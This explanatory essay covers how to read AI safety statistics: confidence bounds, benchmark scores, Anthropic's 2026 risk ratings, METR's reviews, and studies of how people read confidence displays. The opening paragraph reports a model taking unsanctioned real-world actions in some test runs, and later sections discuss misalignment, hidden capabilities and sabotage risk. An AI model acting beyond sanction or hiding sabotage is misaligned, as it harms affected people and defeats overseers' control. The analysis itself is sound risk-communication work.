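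Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in another test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. An ordinary customer cannot tell from either the 21% or the one in 47,000 how often Claude will do this.

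### A confidence level that disappears

The 3,000 clean tests in the running example support the claim "with 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of requests like those we tested get an unsafe answer". An editor might shorten this to "99.9% safe".

The short version leaves out the confidence level, the kind of requests and who judged the answers. It also presents an upper limit as an estimate. With a uniform prior, the mean estimate of the unsafe rate after those tests was 0.033%, about a third of the 0.1% limit. The short version therefore sounds too certain, because it omits the chance that the limit is wrong, but it can also make the system look worse than the evidence suggests.

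The error becomes much larger when someone applies the short version, "99.9% safe", to one answer. Under the earlier assumptions, an answer that followed eleven rejected drafts had a 51% chance of being unsafe, about 500 times the 0.1% that the label implies. Correcting the error requires restoring the full claim about the procedure and calculating the output probability separately.

### A benchmark score and a rate in use

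A developer often measures safety or accuracy on a *benchmark*, a fixed list of test questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two things that a benchmark score can measure. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to them.

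The two readings may have the same score, but their uncertainty differs. Suppose a developer tests 100 prompts and samples 30 answers to each. One prompt always gets an unsafe answer and the other 99 never do. The unsafe rate on this benchmark is 1%, and rerunning it would give 1% every time.

The rate over similar prompts is much less certain, because the developer has seen only one bad prompt in 100. The exact 95% confidence interval is 0.03% to 5.4%. If the developer treated the 3,000 answers as independent tests, the interval would be about 0.7% to 1.4%, which is far too narrow for a claim about new prompts.

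Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, explains that the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set of questions.

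Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates both each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. It requires more assumptions but gives narrower intervals when those assumptions hold. They applied it to 22 language models and three benchmarks.

The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their results varied more from question to question than on the fallacy task. An average doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal to a user who hopes a second try will fix a wrong answer.

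Generalized accuracy covers questions like those on the benchmark, so it may differ from accuracy in actual use, where people may ask different questions. A model that scores 99% on difficult safety prompts could fail on far more or far less than 1% of office workers' requests. The developer in the running example avoided this problem by drawing the 3,000 requests from expected use, but that works only as long as actual use matches what the developer expected.

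### Counts and judgments in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July. It covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misaligned models, which are, roughly, models that pursue or do things their developers would find clearly objectionable. The report contains measured counts, test scores and judgments, and a reader has to treat each differently.

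The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) details a gap in safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

Anthropic later had a Claude model scan everything the contractors had written in that period. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and a random 30 from red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

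| Statement | Kind of claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors generated around 133 million exchanges without the filters | Count | Platform records |
| The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts | Count of a checker's verdicts | One Claude model and its instructions |
| Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in 92 transcripts | Count of human verdicts | The readers' ability to recognise misuse |
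| The gap very probably didn't raise real-world risk | Judgment | The counts, the short length of most conversations and other considerations |
| Catastrophic risk from misalignment is low | Judgment | A chain of arguments about the models and safeguards |

Staff read all 62 transcripts, so there is no sampling error for those. The red-teaming sample is weaker evidence. If the 30 transcripts in it came from the 378 flagged ones, finding no misuse in them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 34 concerning transcripts among the others. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic admitted a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of the vendors, so this group wasn't safe to ignore.

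The larger uncertainty is about the transcripts the scan didn't flag. Reading 3,000 of them at random and finding nothing would put the 95% upper bound on the misuse rate at 0.1%, which still allows up to 133,000 cases of misuse in 133 million transcripts. Random reading is a poor way to rule out rare misuse. A better test would be to plant several hundred realistic examples and count how many the scan catches.

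### What "low" means

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The report states its main claims in similar words, without numbers. For example, it calls strong hidden capabilities "unlikely" and a severe, widespread and undetected form of misalignment "very unlikely".

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi goes through Anthropic's definitions of terms such as "pervasive", "known" and "severe". The definitions include no numerical scale for "low", so two readers can accept the rating while assuming probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

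The risk rating reflects the severity of harm as well as its probability. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent, and breaks this into the probability that misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of harm that remains after mitigation. A 1% chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths give the same expected harm, one death. Someone who reads "low risk" as "unlikely to happen" may therefore miss a fairly likely but limited harm.

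Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. Anthropic supports its "very unlikely" claim with four arguments, two for this kind of misalignment being "unlikely" and two for it being "somewhat unlikely". Suppose someone starts at 50%, and either of two arguments alone would lower the probability to 10%. If the arguments are independent, together they lower it to about 1.2%. If they rely on the same assumption, the probability may stay close to 10%. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong hidden capabilities, so the arguments are partly dependent.

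Anthropic said it raised the rating because it had become more uncertain, after a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. It added that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. Anthropic repeated this reason in the system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for its later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

This is a coherent position if the rating expresses a posterior. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has 95% credence in its arguments, and that the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% if they are right and 10% if they are wrong. The overall probability is

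0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.6%

More than four-fifths of the risk estimate comes from the chance that the arguments are wrong. Evidence that lowers confidence in the arguments can therefore raise the estimate, even if the arguments still imply a risk of 0.1%.

The Next Web described the change inaccurately, writing that Anthropic "raised the number to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence". The rating is a word, not a number, and the incidents that caused the uncertainty were new evidence.

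After learning about the missing filters, Anthropic also raised its February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The February models and safeguards hadn't changed, so neither had the frequency of harm they would have caused. Only the company's information had changed, so the revision makes sense for a posterior but would be strange for a measured rate.

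A scale with so few words can also hide changes in risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It later called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low" too, but said it was higher than for previous models.

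Short summaries can misstate a risk rating. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had called the alignment risk "low" while the body called it "very low". A numerical scale would have let readers judge how much the error mattered.

### What METR's reviews add

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Its reviews are useful examples because METR often states which evidence its conclusions depend on.

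In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It also criticised parts of the argument and suspected that Anthropic's tests had missed some misbehaviour. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

That is explicitly a posterior judgment, because METR updated its view based on something that happened after the developer's tests. How much it should have updated depends on how soon a dangerous model would cause a visible incident. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 2% probability that the model is dangerous. If a dangerous model had a 50% chance of causing a visible incident in those weeks, the lack of visible incidents lowers the reviewer's probability to 1%. If the chance was only 5%, perhaps because the model would wait or hide its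 sabotage, the reviewer's probability falls only to 1.9%.

The weeks of use also can't count towards the case in Anthropic's original assessment, because they came later. This difference between a conclusion and the case for it became more important in May.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February report's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff about what the model could do. METR criticised the survey's small sample and how its questions were framed, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

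The missing answer makes little difference. If all 16 people had answered no, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar staff who would answer yes would be 17%. With 15 answers, all no, it would be 18%. Both figures describe staff opinions, which is a larger problem than the missing answer. Turning them into a probability of catastrophe requires estimates of how reliable those opinions are and of how an automated researcher would lead to harm.

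METR agreed with Anthropic's "very low" risk rating, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on the report alone. It agreed because its own later tests and the lack of public reports of automation suggested that the model wasn't capable enough. A reader who checks only whether an outside reviewer "agrees" would miss that METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the published evidence supported the rating.

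The reviewers' access matters for the same reason. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They say that Anthropic removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed.

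A right of veto can still affect how much the public can learn from a favourable review. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that half of all reviews are unfavourable and a developer blocks 80% of those. Then 83% of the published reviews will be favourable, compared with 50% of all reviews. Nothing suggests that Anthropic blocked a review, but a reader needs to know the publication terms to interpret a set of favourable ones.

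METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because a model can become capable enough to trigger a warning before it makes catastrophe likely, so a regulator can't infer from a finding of low risk which thresholds a model has crossed.

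### A checklist for readers

1. Write out the fraction behind each percentage. The bottom number may count requests, answers, accepted answers, transcripts or repeated studies.
2. Ask what would vary if someone repeated the work. If only the calibration data or the test questions would change, the percentage isn't the probability that a particular answer is safe.
3. Compare the summary with the body of the report. Look for a missing confidence level, a different rating or an upper bound that has become an estimate.
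4. For a checker or a search, find out how many known unsafe cases it faced and how it came by them. Then ask how common unsafe cases were before the check.
5. Check whether the test questions were a fixed list or a sample, and how closely they resemble the intended use.
6. For a word such as "low", ask whether it rates a probability or an expected harm, and which number would move it to the next level.
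7. Note the date of each judgment and the evidence available then. If a reviewer agrees with a conclusion, check whether the reviewer also accepts the argument for it.
8. Before relying on one answer, look for facts that set it apart from the average, such as an unusual prompt or a string of rejected drafts.

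## Stating each number to a decision maker

Anyone writing a safety statement should start from the decision it will inform. The table gives a short sentence for a board that approves the assistant, an insurer that limits its total harm and a nurse who reads one answer, along with a tempting but wrong sentence. It assumes 10 million answers a day.

| Decision | Model sentence | Tempting wrong version | Why it is wrong |
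|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the assistant | "With 95% confidence, at most 1 in 1,000 answers to requests like those we tested is unsafe." | "Each answer has a 95% chance of being safe." | The 95% is how often the statistical method gives a true bound. It isn't a share of answers. |
| Limiting total harm | "With 95% confidence, the average number of unsafe answers is at most 10,000 a day." | "On 95% of days, fewer than 10,000 answers will be unsafe." | The assistant has one unsafe rate. If that rate is really 0.2%, about 20,000 answers will be unsafe every day. |
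| Acting on one answer | "The checker rejected four drafts before this one, and we put the probability that it is unsafe at 15%. Other reasonable assumptions give 1.4% to 38%." | "This answer is 99.9% safe." | The 99.9% covers all answers, and nearly all of those passed the checker on the first or second draft. |

### A full statement about the procedure

The short sentence is enough for a headline, but a board also needs to know what the bound rests on. A full version for the running example could read:

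> We tested the assistant, with its current model, system prompt, checker and redrafting rule, on 3,000 requests sampled at random from the kinds we expect users to send. Human reviewers read every answer and found none that met our written definition of unsafe. With 95% confidence, at most 1 in 1,000 answers to such requests meets that definition. The bound no longer applies if we change any part of the assistant, if users start sending different kinds of request, or if we learn that the reviewers miss unsafe answers.

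The last sentence is useful only if someone can check it. "If medical questions exceed 10% of requests" is better than "if use changes significantly", because an operator can measure that share every week.

### From rates to daily counts

At 10 million answers a day, an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of unsafe answers gives an upper bound of 10,000 unsafe answers a day. With a uniform prior, the best estimate after 3,000 clean tests is about 3,300 a day, and a board should see both numbers.

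Nearly all of this uncertainty is about the rate itself, and chance adds little. If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 and the answers were independent, the daily count would be between about 9,800 and 10,200 on 95% of days.

Counts also show when the evidence is too weak for the decision. Suppose an insurer will cover at most 1,000 unsafe answers a day. At 10 million answers a day, the unsafe rate must be at most 1 in 10,000, and the developer needs about 30,000 tests with no unsafe answers to claim that with 95% confidence. After only 3,000 such tests, a uniform prior gives a 26% probability that the rate is that low. The insurer should also ask what traffic was used to calculate the count, because twice as many answers at the same rate means twice as many unsafe ones.

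Some unsafe answers do far more harm than others. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) describe a risk by what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They object to defining risk as probability times consequence because this treats a rare disaster and a frequent minor loss as the same.

An insurer might therefore want separate counts for rude answers and for dangerous drug doses. But neither appeared in the 3,000 clean tests, so the upper bound for each is the same, 10,000 a day. To show that dangerous doses are rarer, the developer needs other evidence, such as a large test made up only of questions about drugs.

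Kaplan and Garrick also argue that a risk can't be called acceptable on its own, only in comparison with the costs and benefits of the alternatives. In the running example, if one prompt in 1,000 is hard, an assistant that redrafts until a draft passes gives about 5,200 unsafe answers a day. If it stops after three rejections, it gives about 400 unsafe answers a day and leaves about 10,750 requests unanswered, most of them hard prompts. A board can choose between these two designs more sensibly than it can decide whether 5,200 unsafe answers a day is acceptable.

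### A full statement about one answer

A probability for a single answer depends on what the assessor knew and assumed, so the statement has to include both. For the answer that followed four rejected drafts, it could read:

> The checker rejected four drafts before it passed this answer. We don't know how common hard prompts are. Before our 3,000 clean tests, we considered it equally plausible that they made up 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 prompts. On that basis, the probability that this answer is unsafe is 15%. It would be 38% if we knew the share was 1 in 1,000, 11% if it was 1 in 10,000 and 1.4% if it was 1 in 100,000. We have not yet compared our probabilities with reviewers' verdicts on past answers.

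The final sentence would change as evidence came in. If reviewers found 11 unsafe answers among 30 that had also followed four rejections, the statement could give "about 38%" and cite the 30 cases. A good record over all answers would not replace evidence from cases like these.

A nurse doesn't have time for the whole statement. She needs the probability and a recommendation, such as checking the dose with a pharmacist before giving it, and she can ask for the rest. The pharmacy manager who writes the rule for such cases needs the whole statement.

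### Giving both numbers without merging them

The 95% confidence level and the 99.9% safety bound describe the procedure, so "we are 95% confident that this answer is 99.9% safe" wrongly applies them to a single answer.

Engineers have had a better format since at least 1981. Kaplan and Garrick thought people argued about probability largely because they used one word for two ideas. They reserved *frequency* for the result of repeated trials, including imagined ones, and *probability* for a degree of belief. They used a lottery with 1,000 numbered coupons to give degrees of belief a common scale. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has of drawing number 632 or lower.

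They then combined the two in a format they called *probability of frequency*. An analyst lists the possible frequencies of an event, gives each a probability, and can then say, for example, "we are 90% confident that the frequency is no higher than this". With a uniform prior and 3,000 clean tests, there is a 5% probability that the assistant gives fewer than about 170 unsafe answers a day, a 50% probability of fewer than 2,300, and a 95% probability of fewer than 10,000.

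"Confident" in that format means a degree of belief, unlike the 95% in the Clopper-Pearson bound. The two methods give almost the same number here, so a writer can easily confuse the two meanings. Naming the prior, or saying that there isn't one, prevents this.

Averaging over the possible frequencies gives the probability that the next answer is unsafe, 0.033%. As Kaplan and Garrick note, the possible frequencies can't be recovered from that average. A probability of 0.033% could mean that the rate is certainly 0.033%, or that there is a 1 in 30 chance of a 1% rate and otherwise no risk at all. An insurer would face about 3,300 unsafe answers every day in the first case, and a 1 in 30 chance of 100,000 every day in the second.

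A prior on the overall rate doesn't help with an answer that followed four rejections, because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of prompt. The share of hard prompts affects both the daily total and the single answer, so a prior on that share can support statements about both.

| Share of prompts that are hard | Probability of this share after the clean tests | Unsafe answers a day | Risk of an answer that followed four rejections |
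|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.5% | 5,200 | 38% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 41.7% | 620 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 47.8% | 160 | 1.4% |

Weighting the last column by these probabilities gives 9% rather than 15%, because the four rejections also raise the probability of the 1 in 1,000 share from 10.5% to 28%.

Kaplan and Garrick believed that two rational people with the same information must arrive at the same probabilities. The example doesn't support that, since nothing in the tests or the log requires anyone to start with equal weights on the three shares. The table also takes the checker's pass rates as known. A statement that gives both numbers should therefore keep the prior-free bound for the procedure:

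> With 95% confidence, at most 10,000 of the 10 million answers a day are unsafe on average. This bound comes from 3,000 tests that produced no unsafe answers, and it requires no prior. This particular answer followed four rejected drafts, and we put the probability that it is unsafe at 15%. That figure depends on how common we assume hard prompts are, and other reasonable assumptions give 1.4% to 38%.

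### A 30% chance of what?

Even a well-founded percentage can confuse people without a reference class. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what that forecast means. They could choose rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region.

When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers surveyed chose this meaning, but only between a fifth and a third of people in the four European cities did. The most popular choice in each of those cities was that it would rain 30% of the time. Some people, answering in their own words, said that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

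People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right meaning (a correlation of 0.2). The misreadings had little effect on what people said they would do. Those who chose the right meaning said they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, on average, compared with 54% and 51% for the other two groups.

Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought this meant that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He began saying instead that three to five out of every ten patients have such a problem, and his patients seemed less anxious.

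Psychologists call a count of this kind a *natural frequency*. The story isn't an experiment, and the psychiatrist both replaced a percentage with a count and made clear that he was counting patients. "30–50% of my patients" might have worked just as well.

People misread AI confidence in much the same way. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them answers marked with a confidence level. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, so she wouldn't need to check it herself. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

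A reader could take "This answer has a 15% risk" to mean that 15% of its text is unsafe. A clearer version is "of 100 answers that followed four rejected drafts, we would expect about 15 to be unsafe". Because this wording can suggest that somebody counted the unsafe answers, which nobody has, the writer should add that the number could be as low as 1 or as high as 38.

### Words such as "unlikely"

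According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), research has found that people interpret "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" similarly enough for doctors and intelligence analysts to use them as a standard scale.

Such a scale works poorly for AI safety because most of the rates of interest fall into its lowest category. Unsafe rates of 1% and 0.001% are both "very unlikely", but at 10 million answers a day the first means 100,000 unsafe answers and the second means 100.

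Words for probability are also unreliable if a language model summarises a risk report. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites research in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it described something they treated as true. A number in the original report is less open to this kind of reinterpretation.

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment that compared words with percentages. In June 2025, they showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Depending on the group, the answer came with a label of high or low confidence, a figure of 85% or 30%, a list of sources, some other indicator or nothing. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with the labels than with the percentages. Extra trust is useful only if the answer is reliable, so this result isn't a reason to prefer labels. No group saw a label and a number together, so the experiment can't show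 whether adding a number to a word helps.

Stating a probability in both words and numbers, as in "very unlikely (less than 1 in 1,000)", makes it easy to read and lets two people who disagree about the number find that out.

### Whether people use the numbers

The confidence indicators in that experiment had little effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers with high-confidence indicators at 3.77 and those with low-confidence indicators at 3.62. They also barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, rating them at 3.78 and 3.63. One of the wrong answers recommended starting a blood pressure drug at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

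People's trust rose by about 0.5 points when they learned the answer was right and fell by 1.4 when they learned it was wrong. It fell further if the wrong answer had come with high confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be better for people seeking information. But participants only rated a screenshot, so the study doesn't show what they would do with a real prescription.

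In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people to make decisions about eight hard medical questions. Each question came with an answer from an AI model, and half of these answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. Everyone could follow links and search the web before deciding.

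None of the scores made people more accurate. The group without scores got 66% of the questions right, and the other groups got between 62% and 65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People agreed with roughly half of the wrong answers whether they saw scores or not.

The scores did change behaviour in other ways. People who saw a score for each word agreed with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67%. Those who saw scores for each reasoning step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people without scores, so more detail about uncertainty can lead people to check less.

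The scores came from the model itself, and such scores are often overconfident. The experiment therefore shows the effect of typical displays, and well-tested probabilities might do better. Until there is evidence that they do, an operator shouldn't rely on a displayed risk to protect users. If an answer has a 15% risk of giving a dangerous dose, holding it for a pharmacist to review is safer than showing it to the nurse with the risk displayed.

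Another option is to show a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with sets of a fixed size. Both kinds of set had the same coverage guarantee, so the guarantee can't explain the difference. Conformal sets probably helped more because they are longer for harder cases, so people can see when to take care.

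Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, are more doubtful about prediction sets. A doctor who sees a calibrated probability for each diagnosis can weigh it against the harm of missing that disease. If she sees a set of three diagnoses instead, she can't tell which is most likely, so she has to invent her own rule for using the set. They also found that some medical papers describe coverage guarantees as "personalized" or "individualized", which repeats the common mistake about confidence intervals.

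They also criticise accuracy as a measure of good decisions. A doctor who orders a test for melanoma when psoriasis is more likely may be acting sensibly, because missing a melanoma is much worse than missing psoriasis. The same criticism applies to experiments that measure a display only by how many answers people get right. A display that led nurses to check more doses could prevent serious harm without making their first guesses more accurate.

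### What official texts ask for

The most detailed official requirements are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary and gives companies one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and their large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code must "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each such risk. They may express the estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, including one entirely in words. The examples include a rating of "moderate", a matrix entry of "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and ranges of percentages and of damage in euros.

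A company can therefore comply without giving any number. The chapter also doesn't specify whether a probability should be a frequency or a degree of belief. The probability of a catastrophe that has never happened can hardly be a measured frequency, but a company could still present a test result as if it were that frequency. The requirement concerns the model's risks as a whole, so it doesn't entitle a user to a probability for one answer.

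Other parts of the chapter match the full statements above more closely. A company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, it must update its report. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Its decision must include a safety margin for uncertainty, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

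Companies must also describe their assumptions about how people will use the model, and provide at least five random samples from each relevant test. Five samples can help a regulator understand what a test was like, but they are too few to reliably reveal rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 were unsafe, five random answers would include an unsafe one only 0.5% of the time.

The Commission's AI Office, which receives these reports, also discussed at a July 2026 meeting how data on real use after release could complement earlier tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, a news item from a digital policy project. Such data could show whether the tested requests still resemble real ones.

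American guidance is voluntary and mostly about measurement. Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and disclose their assumptions. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide with a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST wrote the guide mainly for technical staff but also asked business decision-makers and procurement specialists to comment.

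### When the tests don't represent real use

Sometimes it may be more honest not to give a number. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, using prediction sets that aimed for 90% coverage. Four of the five met the target on test patients from the original dataset. On hospital records from another source, coverage fell to between 21% and 25%.

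A hospital that had copied "90%" into its risk report would have been badly misled. A caveat about different patients wouldn't have helped much, because readers couldn't have inferred from it how far coverage would fall. On this view, a developer whose tests don't represent the intended use should leave the percentage out, because people remember the number and forget the caveat.

Kaplan and Garrick took nearly the opposite view, arguing that people need probabilities precisely when data are scarce. They were answering a common objection that analysts had too little data to use probability. They described statistics as the science of handling data and probability as the science of handling the lack of it. Someone still has to decide whether the hospital may use the assistant, and leaving out the probability doesn't make that decision less risky.

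Words such as "low" can also hide large disagreements. Board members who write down numbers can see that they disagree and ask each other for reasons.

Critics of nuclear risk studies objected that no analysis can list everything that might go wrong. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a category for "other" scenarios and estimating its probability from the fact that none has happened yet. This works only if people would have noticed such a scenario if it had happened. Three thousand clean tests are evidence against unknown harms that the tests could trigger and the reviewers could recognise, but not against a harm that appears only in hospitals.

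Both sides are right about different numbers. A bound from test data has no meaning for a population that the tests didn't sample, so the developer should withhold it for that use. A degree of belief needs no such sample, and the developer can give one as long as nobody mistakes it for a measurement. If a hospital with 2,000 requests a day wanted to use the assistant, the statement could read:

> Our tests included no hospital requests, so they give no bound on the unsafe rate in hospital use. Three assessors who know the assistant estimated that rate by judgment, and their untested estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. At 2,000 requests a day, that is between one unsafe answer every five days and 40 a day.

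A board would probably refuse approval on that evidence, or allow only a trial in which staff check every answer. If the board had read only that the risk was "low", it might have approved the assistant. After 3,000 checked answers, the trial would also let the developer calculate the missing bound for hospital use.
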